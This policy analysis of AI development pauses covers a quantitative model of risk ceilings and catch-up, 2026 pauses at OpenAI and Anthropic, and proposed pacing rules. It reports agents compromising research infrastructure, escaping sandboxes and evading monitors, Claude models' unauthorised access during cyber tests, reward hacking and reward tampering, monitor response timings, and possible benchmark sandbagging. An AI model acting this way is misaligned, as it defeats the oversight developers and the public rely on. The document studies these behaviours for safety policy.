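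A regulator then promises a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling limits the hazard to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The deadline requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so that a rival cannot catch up. Added to the 18 months at full speed, this allows 30 months in total.

Whether anyone can keep both promises depends on the last and most capable model. Without any safety knowledge, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month. At that rate the average wait for a catastrophe would be about eleven days. This is 57 times the ceiling, and getting down to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings, since $2^{5.8}$ is roughly 57. At 2.9 months each, these take at least 17.2 months. If $a$ is the true productivity of safety research as a fraction of Gan's assumed value, the minimum time is

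$$T \ge \frac{\ln 57}{0.236\,a} \approx \frac{17.2}{a}\ \text{months}$$

where 0.236 is the fastest monthly growth of $S$. The deadline requires $T \le 30$, so $a$ must be at least $17.2/30 \approx 0.57$. If research is half as productive as assumed, the developer needs about 34 months, and no rule can keep both promises. Pausing at a different time or rearranging the work doesn't help, because the knowledge has to exist before the last model does. The real requirement is stricter than 0.57, since this calculation puts all compute into safety research for the whole period and leaves none for building models.

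A regulator could keep the ceiling anyway and accept the delay. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the rule Gan simulates would delay progress by 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, by 52. The total risk might then rise, because a low monthly hazard adds up over enough months. If full-speed risk stays at 75%, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points at half productivity and by 20.1 points at a quarter. The result at half productivity depends on how Gan sets up the comparison. If the models are equally dangerous before any safety research, weaker research makes the full-speed path worse too, and the rule lowers the probability from 93.5% to 88.1%. Either way, a monthly ceiling only loosely limits total risk, since a hazard of exactly 0.0492 per month for 30 months would allow a 77% chance of catastrophe.

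### Learning first and then repeating the original path

Gan's main policy, called learn-then-replay, comes close to the theoretical minimum. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its compute into safety research and does not make its models more capable. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, but a year later.

After a year the developer has four times as much compute, so it can replay the original research with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. The other 87.5% can go to safety research for the remaining 18 months. Step hazard returns when development resumes and doubles the danger of the last stretch, so the developer needs an extra halving beyond the 5.8 by the end. Allowing for this and for the compute spent on capability research, the policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results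 don't show whether any policy would work.

At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% figure assumes full productivity, so the comparison slightly understates the policy's benefit. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years, because most of that value comes late, when the models are best. A company without revenue for those 30 months would probably need outside money to survive.

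Cheaper versions exist if the regulator can be more confident that safety research works:

| Policy | Months of learning first | Lowest productivity that keeps the ceiling | Catastrophe probability at the assumed productivity | Five-year services lost | Two-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | – | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Replay with all spare compute in safety research | 12 | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | 100% |
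| Replay with the usual 5% in safety research | 12 | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
| Cheapest replay that keeps the ceiling at the assumed productivity | 7.5 | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

These magnitudes rest on estimates from the AI Futures Project, which supplied the 18 months, the 75% probability and the estimate behind the deadline that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. It also estimated that requiring safety cases and capping each company's risk would lower the probability to about 40%. Gan modeled those rules as a 12-month pause at the start and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce the 40%. The benefit of pausing is therefore built into the model, so the results are not evidence that pausing works, but they show how the answer changes with the productivity of safety research.

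The extrapolation is also long. Gan's pause that yields 40% ends with fewer than four halvings of hazard, while learn-then-replay needs nearly seven. The model assumes that the last halvings take no more research than the first, which would fail if researchers solved the easy problems first. Lifland works for the group whose judgements Gan used, but he thinks that reaching very small risk would take many years. That is hard to reconcile with a 2% risk after one year of learning, and one possible explanation is that later halvings are harder.

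Changing some of the other assumptions has only a modest effect on the thresholds. In surveys, AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5% to 10%, far below 75%. Starting from 5% leaves the thresholds at 0.57 and 0.69, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, to 0.0018 a month. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers' five-year loss rises to 43%. The assumption that lessons from early models still protect later ones matters much more. If half of that knowledge stops being useful as models improve, even Gan's assumed productivity is too low for learn-then-replay to work.

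### Early pauses and late pauses

The value of one more month of pause depends on how much danger lies ahead and how dangerous the current model already is. Gan measures it as the cumulative hazard saved:

$$v = mA - w$$

Here $m$ is the safety knowledge gained in that month, $A$ is the hazard still ahead, and $w$ is the state hazard of waiting with the current model. At the start, with the usual amount of safety research, the value is $0.086 \times 1.386 - 0.002 \approx 0.117$. It falls as development continues and turns negative just before month 16, because by then the current model is dangerous to keep running and less future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

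In Gan's full-speed scenario, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months, and the monthly hazard passes the ceiling at month 13. A developer that waited for unmistakable danger could easily miss the period when a pause would be useful. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, which suggests how hard it would be to tell where a company was in such a scenario.

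The benefit of a pause also depends on how the developer uses the chips it frees up. A 12-month pause started at the best time lowers the probability of catastrophe by 55 percentage points if research compute moves into safety work, but by only 12 points if all the compute goes to serving customers. This fits Amodei's insistence that companies use the time well, and it is a reason to ask any company announcing a pause how it will use its chips.

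Bostrom developed a case for delaying a pause in a 2026 paper on timing, arguing that stronger models may make safety research more productive. Gan tests this by letting productivity triple over the period. With that change alone, an immediate pause is still best. If half of early knowledge goes out of date instead, the best start moves to about month 2, for a negligible gain. With both changes, the best start is month 9, and a pause then lowers the probability by 48 percentage points instead of 45. Starting too early does little harm in these examples, but starting after month 16 can make things worse.

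This is a reason not to wait for slightly better models once current ones are good enough to learn from. It doesn't settle whether a pause in 2023 would have been worthwhile, because Gan's scenario begins when AI can already automate software engineering, and Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that safety research has become far more than three times as productive since 2023.

### How progress could catch up

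Even if a pause produces useful safety research, AI development may quickly make up the lost progress once the pause ends. Karnofsky raised this concern in 2023. He preferred a global pause covering larger models, the hardware for training them, and new algorithms. He worried that campaigners would instead get a partial pause, such as a temporary ban on large training runs while companies went on building data centres and improving their methods. Once that ended, progress might be much faster than if nobody had paused, and the international race more intense. He also thought people might lift the ban for bad reasons, for example because they accepted inadequate safeguards or decided that the campaigners had raised a false alarm.

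The same year, the AI researcher Nora Belrose estimated how much hardware would improve during a pause, in a passage quoted in PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued, better chips alone would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years. Lifting the pause all at once would make this compute overhang available immediately, and capability could jump.

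Better chips alone make little difference over a pause of about a year. At Belrose's rate, they would provide only about a third more computing power for the same money. In Gan's scenario, compute grows fourfold in a year, which requires companies to keep buying chips and building data centres. They might do so during a pause if they expected it to be short or could sell the capacity to customers. A long pause with no clear end would give investors good reasons to stop paying.

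Better algorithms add to the overhang. If they kept halving the compute needed for a given capability every nine months, they would multiply the developer's effective compute by about 2.5 over a one-year pause. With a fourfold increase in chips as well, the developer would restart with roughly ten times its former effective compute. This estimate is probably too high, since researchers usually test new methods by training models, and a pause on large training runs would slow them down.

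Gan's model gives an estimate of how much delay survives. It includes the growth in compute but no algorithmic progress during the pause. Suppose a developer pauses at the start for $\delta$ months and then goes back to spending half its compute on capability research. With Gan's numbers, the delay that remains when it reaches the final level of capability is

$$12\,\log_2\!\left[1 + \frac{2^{\delta/12} - 1}{2^{18/12}}\right]\ \text{months}$$

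The first new model after a 12- or 24-month pause arrives late by the full length of the pause, but the delay then shrinks as progress catches up. A 12-month pause delays the end by only 5.2 months, less than half its length, and a 24-month pause delays it by 12.5 months.

By the same formula, the remaining 18 months of development would take about 11 months after a 12-month pause, 6.5 months after a 24-month pause, and about one month after a five-year pause. Compute is unlikely to double every six months through a five-year pause, but the pattern is the one Karnofsky and Belrose feared, in which a longer pause leads to faster progress afterwards and leaves testers less time between one model and the next.

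Catching up can lower risk in Gan's model. A developer with more compute spends less time at each dangerous level of capability, which lowers state hazard. As a result, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. A similar pause starting at month 15 raises it by almost 8 points, because the developer spends a year with a much more dangerous model. The benefit of the early pause depends on the doubtful assumption, which Gan acknowledges, that a jump in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year. If testers need time to notice problems between models, faster jumps are riskier and a compute overhang could eliminate the benefit.

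### Replies to the catch-up objection

PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, calls overhang a serious concern and supports halting relevant improvements in hardware and algorithms too. This would work if governments could enforce it. They can trace chips and large data centres, but PauseAI admits that software is harder to track, so some algorithmic progress would probably continue. Halting hardware progress would also be expensive. One reader of Karnofsky's essay objected that a halt of more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies such as the chip designer Nvidia, and doubted that the public would support it.

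PauseAI also argues that governments should not lift a pause until developers know how to build AI safely. If everyone kept to that, the speed of progress afterwards would matter less. But pauses can end for political reasons, and PauseAI itself expects any real pause to be a compromise. In 2023, Karnofsky thought an American law stopping larger training runs until there was a convincing, science-backed way to limit the risks would probably be good, even if it did not restrict hardware or algorithms. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next administration was likely to overturn it, enforcement was patchy, and hardware and algorithms kept improving. He stressed that he was unsure about both judgements. The distinction seems right, because a pause that everyone expects to end soon encourages companies to prepare for the race afterwards.

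A more promising approach is to restart gradually. Karnofsky's ideal pause would end once developers could advance AI a limited amount with negligible catastrophic risk, and the pause would resume before the next dangerous level. He thought this cycle might last for decades. PauseAI would let regulators approve particular training runs, partly because researchers may need stronger models to learn how to make them safe. Both proposals avoid using all the accumulated compute at once, and they require someone to decide how large a step is safe.

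In learn-then-replay, the developer uses only enough of its accumulated compute to repeat its original pace, which preserves the full 12-month delay, and can put the rest into safety research. This works only if the limit on capability research stays in place after the pause. A developer with four times its former compute would have a strong incentive to exceed the limit, especially if a rival was close behind.

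Gan's results also suggest that catching up removes much more of the delay than of the safety benefit. After a year-long pause with extra safety research, the probability of catastrophe is 15% if the developer repeats its original pace and 20% if it returns to full research and catches up, compared with 75% without the pause. The knowledge gained during the pause continues to protect later models even when they arrive sooner. This again assumes that faster jumps are no more dangerous than slow ones, and that safety research doesn't itself speed up capabilities. If a fifth of the safety compute also advances capabilities, a pause followed by catch-up lowers the probability by 49 percentage points instead of 55.

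## Pauses by single companies in 2026

Gan's scenario involves a year-long pause. Companies' pauses in 2026 mostly lasted weeks, and each stopped only one part of a company's work. The main cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of the evidence for what stopped and when comes from their own posts.

| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | Hold ended in June |
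| April, for about a month | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | Ended after an overhaul |
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, for two weeks; its largest run for longer | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed after 11 days |
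| From 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No sign of a release by the end of November |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Due to start in January 2027 |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Continues until misuse detection improves |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of a new model in capability research for its first 14 days | On trial |

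### OpenAI's summer pause

On 20 July, a day before it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that the company shut down the container service it used for training. (Containers are isolated software environments in which a model can run code.) On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability.

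OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools with internet access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it published its update *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

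OpenAI continued other research, including smaller training runs and evaluations to see how its models behaved. It moved safety and alignment work into secured environments first.

Most of the repairs were to those research environments. OpenAI had concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so the weakness was in the systems where its staff trained and tested models. It isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network restrictions and removed shared services that attackers might exploit.

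OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Software now inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is for a possible breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep going for up to an hour unless an automatic block stops it first. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and this extra computing is still needed after the pause.

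METR reviewed the Hugging Face incident itself, but the dates and scope of the pause come from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had restarted its large training run 23 days earlier, so the summer repairs had left at least one gap.

This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and using them internally with tools. Customers seem to have kept their access, since the company mentioned restarting only reinforcement learning and internal inference (running a trained model inside the company) in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Both activities resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits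 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that take more effort to exploit.

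The same exercise turned up a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have since released one and published a record of the flaw, which is one of the few results of a 2026 pause that outsiders can check.

OpenAI's other repairs have weaker outside confirmation. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

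On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. KTVU's list of the year's incidents, published about two months later, includes the halt but no subsequent release, so the model had probably not reached the public by then. Halting the release did not by itself prevent OpenAI from using the model internally.

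Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described Astra as its most aligned model to date and far more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to stay within its authorised scope. The next version of Astra then had problems with unauthorised behaviour. A good result for one model therefore seems to be weak evidence about its successor, even when the two share a name.

### Anthropic's interruptions from February to August

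Anthropic's longest delay of the year was to the release of Mythos, a model that could find and exploit old flaws in widely used software. The company held it back from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches article by a software developer. An unauthorised group still gained access to Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced the model.

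Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on safety engineering at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that withholding Mythos served Anthropic's "safety first" image and made it harder for experts to check the company's claims. In remarks reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she noted that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing security tools or published its false positive rate. A company can address this objection without a public release by giving independent testers access, as Anthropic later did.

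Two smaller interruptions affected training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on an early version of Mythos and resumed from a saved copy. The model had begun reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task properly. For example, it addressed notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and it exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

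By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments (the tasks, tools and scoring with which a model learns) faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which might teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, a narrower step than stopping training. It rebuilt the system, flagged more than 10% of the environments as defective and reinstated them only after repairs. Around the same time, it stopped most work on new product features while engineers moved to security.

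The August pauses followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Stopping evaluations also creates a safety risk, because the company uses them to learn what a model can do.

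While the evaluations were paused, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, ends the task, and alerts a person. It adapted the classifier for training so that models would not learn to evade it. It also asked outside testers to verify that their sandboxes were sealed, state the limits of each exercise in the prompt, and monitor tests as they ran.

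By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed external and internal evaluations and most reinforcement learning. Some high-risk environments still needed manual review or a newer classifier. An independent review by METR was still only planned, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Anthropic had therefore restarted most of the work before any outsider had confirmed the fixes.

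### Anthropic's November delays

Amodei said Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. No incident prompted the delay. Smaller-scale internal research continued, Mynavi News reported. Anthropic could also keep improving models it had already pretrained, so the delay may slow progress by much less than six weeks.

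Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make the weights harder to steal. On alignment, it was improving its training environments and pretraining data. Before using major new algorithms in training, it was also assessing whether they would make models harder to monitor. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work.

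The best outside evidence for the delay is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its weights. Tech Trenches treats this as a sign that Anthropic presented old news as safety leadership, but accepts that the company did reschedule something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Nobody outside the company can confirm the original November date.

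Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough, as Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause on new advanced models in general, but Tech Trenches describes a hold on some of the newer ones. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement.

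The last measure is a trial waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. They may use it for safety and security research once the company has judged it safe for internal use. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before staff use it to help build the next one.

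The wait probably slows development only a little. Researchers can continue capability work with the previous model in the meantime, so each generation should be delayed by less than 14 days. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

### What the pauses cost and what rivals did

OpenAI said that stricter security had caused significant expense and delays to frontier research, and in November it wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly. None of these statements includes a figure, and both companies have an interest in making their sacrifices sound large.

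Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors clearly did not rush to sell, but the rise does not show that they welcomed the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which forces index funds to buy.

The competitive disadvantage of pausing is easier to see in the release dates. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a news item. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, came out in the month Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining. Google says the model ranks first on an index of coding agents. PYMNTS had drawn a similar contrast in August with the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors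 the Gas*.

Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it. This makes it plausible that pausing puts a company at a disadvantage, and may explain why these pauses were short. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

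### Whether the pauses lowered risk

Neither company has measured how much danger a pause removed. OpenAI's most relevant result compares two models on the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, testing whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining and more careful grading, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the summer pause. Astra may also have recognised the tests.

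Anthropic has better evidence that the kind of work it did during its April freeze matters. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

The experiment is a good reason to stop and repair defective environments. It doesn't show how much the April freeze helped, because the test model had concentrated exposure to bad environments, while Anthropic had flagged only a little over a tenth of its normal mix. Reviewers also wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms, so defects remained in training. Anthropic suspects that these defects contributed to the incidents it reported in July.

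The 18,000 security fixes are also hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many remain. As a rough guide, Gan's assumptions imply that six extra weeks of safety research would lower later hazard by about 12% at the usual share of compute, or by about 30% if all compute went to safety. Anthropic moved staff but did not stop its other research, so 12% is probably closer, if the model applies at all.

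### The sceptics and the companies' replies

Tech Trenches makes the fullest case against the November measures. It mainly objects that Anthropic sets the dates, decides what counts as capability or safety research, and decides when it is satisfied. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge that distinction, but he did not say that anyone checks the 14 days or logs which jobs use the new model. The article also notes that products kept shipping and that Anthropic's warnings tended to appear near launches or fundraising, though it admits it cannot prove anyone planned the timing.

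The blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. His deeper objection is that Amodei promises Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but doesn't explain how the company would discover this. OpenAI has likewise promised to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and cites its summer pause as an example of keeping that promise. The pause shows that OpenAI will stop for a couple of weeks after a serious incident, but it is much weaker evidence that the company would stop without a set end date.

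Anthropic responds to the criticism that its measures are partial by saying that a company can put safety ahead of speed internally, but an industry-wide slowdown needs government and other developers. Amodei also defends acting first by appealing to what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practices attract staff and customers, so competitors copy them. OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators is some evidence for this. But thezvi says neither company has given those evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

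The sceptics are right that outsiders cannot verify most of these pauses. Their argument about motives matters less, because a pause that improves a company's image can still lower risk if the company does the work it paused to do. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism of its waiting period by letting an evaluator inspect the record of every job run on a new model in its first 14 days. OpenAI could do the same for its repairs by letting METR and Redwood test the patches they have not yet verified.

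## Rules that would slow every frontier developer

Even a pause that outsiders could verify would bind only the company that announced it. Suppose three companies each create the same monthly risk of catastrophe. If one stops completely, two thirds of the risk remains, and that company may lose customers, investors and researchers to the other two. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) says this is why no company wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that a slowdown would make AI safer. She points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

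Companies could agree to slow down together, but Alaga and Schuett warned that antitrust law may prohibit this. According to The Indian Express, Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI leaves open how its proposed limits would be enforced and what role governments might play.

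A law would bind every company, but legislators first have to decide what it should limit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. He expects governments to try it anyway once the speed of progress alarms them, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. The most detailed proposals so far are from the AI Futures Project (August 2026) and Amodei (30 November).

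### Limits on computing power

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options. The simplest is a full pause on making frontier models more capable, including those a company uses only internally. Regulators could impose it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers. Companies would keep their revenue but have no compute left for training. The group sees this as a stopgap until regulators can enforce rules that let training resume.

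An inspector would have to check that jobs labelled as customer work come from customers, and that the company gets nothing back that is useful for training. Otherwise a company could have an outside firm run its model on practice tasks, grade the results and return them as training data. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Even then, a company could stockpile training data before the pause began, and its engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

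The second option would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute serving customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. An inspector would then only need to check that the work is public, not decide whether it really is safety research. A company could still use the safety compute to improve capabilities, but it would pay for the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors.

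Publication may lead companies to keep their production code and newest algorithms out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less informative about the models that matter. The group is unsure how to weigh this against the benefits of publication. It would start with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it advanced capabilities, and raise the floor to 25% once the arrangement seemed to produce safety research.

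The AI Futures Project assumes that the published research would still help capabilities as much as an extra 5% of compute. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In that model, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the compute used for capability research, and development takes 18 months at full speed.

| What happens to the safety compute | Effective share for capability research | Months of development | Delay in months |
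|---|---|---|---|
| No floors in force | 50% | 18 | 0 |
| None of it helps capabilities | 5% | 33 | 15 |
| It helps as much as the group assumes | 10% | 28 | 10 |
| All of it goes to capabilities | 30% | 21 | 3 |

So the floors would cause a delay of most of a year if the group is right about the spillover, but only about three months if companies could pass off capability research as safety research. Most of the delay therefore depends on the inspector's hardest job, which is telling the two kinds of research apart.

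Regulators would also need to know whether the floors were working. The group suggests measuring capability with an index of benchmarks, some of them private, and tightening the floors if progress is too fast. This would give companies a reason to make their models underperform on the tests. The group thinks auditors could catch this by training the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to do badly.

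### Delays before a model may help build its successor

The third option limits how companies use AI rather than how much compute they have. Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. A model completed in January could write code for customers in February but could not help build its successor until October.

A fixed lag has more effect when models are improving quickly, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind the newest one. When progress is slow, the older model is nearly as good and researchers lose little. The rule might therefore appeal to people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid, since they would expect it to have little effect. It also delays when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

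Amodei proposes a shorter waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI. The AI Futures Project would also like to exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy for companies to abuse. It suggests that companies do AI-assisted safety research only on the compute whose results they must publish.

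Lifland estimates the effect of several waits with the group's forecasting model:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges. The second milestone is delayed more, probably because the wait applies to each new model along the way. By comparison, in Lifland's model Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay has an effect of only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low.

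To enforce a waiting period, inspectors need the date when training ended and a record of what the model has done since. But developers often keep training a model after they start using it, so a company could dispute when the waiting period began. Inspectors would also have to decide which tasks count as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some trial and error.

Amodei's version leaves another gap because it applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. A law could close the gap by comparing each new model with the last one that completed the full wait.

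One reader of the August proposal objected that a nine-month lag would let capabilities build up without real-world feedback on alignment. But the lag doesn't stop a company from releasing a model to the public, and the AI Futures Project expects that companies would usually do so before using it for research. Outsiders would then see how the model behaves before it contributes to research, whereas today companies usually use a model for research first.

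### A ceiling on risk

Gan found that compute floors and lags roughly determine when a capability arrives but not how dangerous it is, and that a risk ceiling does the opposite. Under the AI Futures Project's fourth option, a risk ceiling, the government would appoint several outside assessors with employee-level access to each company. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the company's work causes an irreversible AI takeover in a coming period, and regulators would combine the estimates, using the same weights for every company. A company above the ceiling would have to reduce its risk or stop.

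The group's example is an average of roughly 1% a month for each company. It assumes three frontier companies, 18 months of full-speed development after AI automates coding, and a total risk of about 40% under the new rules. Spreading that risk evenly over 54 company-months reproduces the figure:

$$1 - (1 - 0.40)^{1/(3 \times 18)} \approx 0.9\%$$

But development takes 18 months only if nothing slows it. If the rules add a year, there are 90 company-months, and a total risk of 40% allows only about 0.6% per company-month. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for all 30 months, the combined chance of takeover would be 60%. The example's limit therefore seems too high for the slower development it is meant to produce. The group also expects the early months to be safer than average, so its actual monthly maximum would be higher than 1%. By comparison, Gan's ceiling works out at 1.6%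 for each company.

Even 1% is very high by the standards of other industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread over the hours in a month, a 1% risk is about 14,000 times as high, and the event would be much worse. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this but thinks that getting the risk down to even 1% might be extremely difficult.

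A risk ceiling rewards companies for anything that makes their work safer. A developer could keep training a model whose reasoning people can read, even if the method is ten times less efficient, because assessors would rate it as less risky. If a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, it could withdraw that model and continue other work. A compute floor gives no credit for either choice. A constant compute limit also adds most of its extra time while capabilities are low, when that time is worth less.

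However, the ceiling depends heavily on the assessors' judgement. There is no accepted method for quantifying takeover risk, and informed estimates of the total risk range from a few percent to 75%. Companies would press assessors for lower numbers, and nobody could prove that a given estimate was biased. A company might also keep its risk low for the next few months while neglecting research that would help only later.

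Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a related argument against requiring a company to convince auditors that each model is safe. He says nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and companies might continue dangerous work with official approval. He also thinks a developer that stops only when danger is close may stop too late, like a driver who brakes near a cliff and finds the brakes weaker than expected.

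Westover was writing on the AI Futures Project's blog, where the August proposal had called the risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal regime. The two positions are compatible, because the proposal also said that a ceiling needs more preparation than the other options and recommended starting with simple limits on compute or a lag, but not both.

### Amodei's five principles

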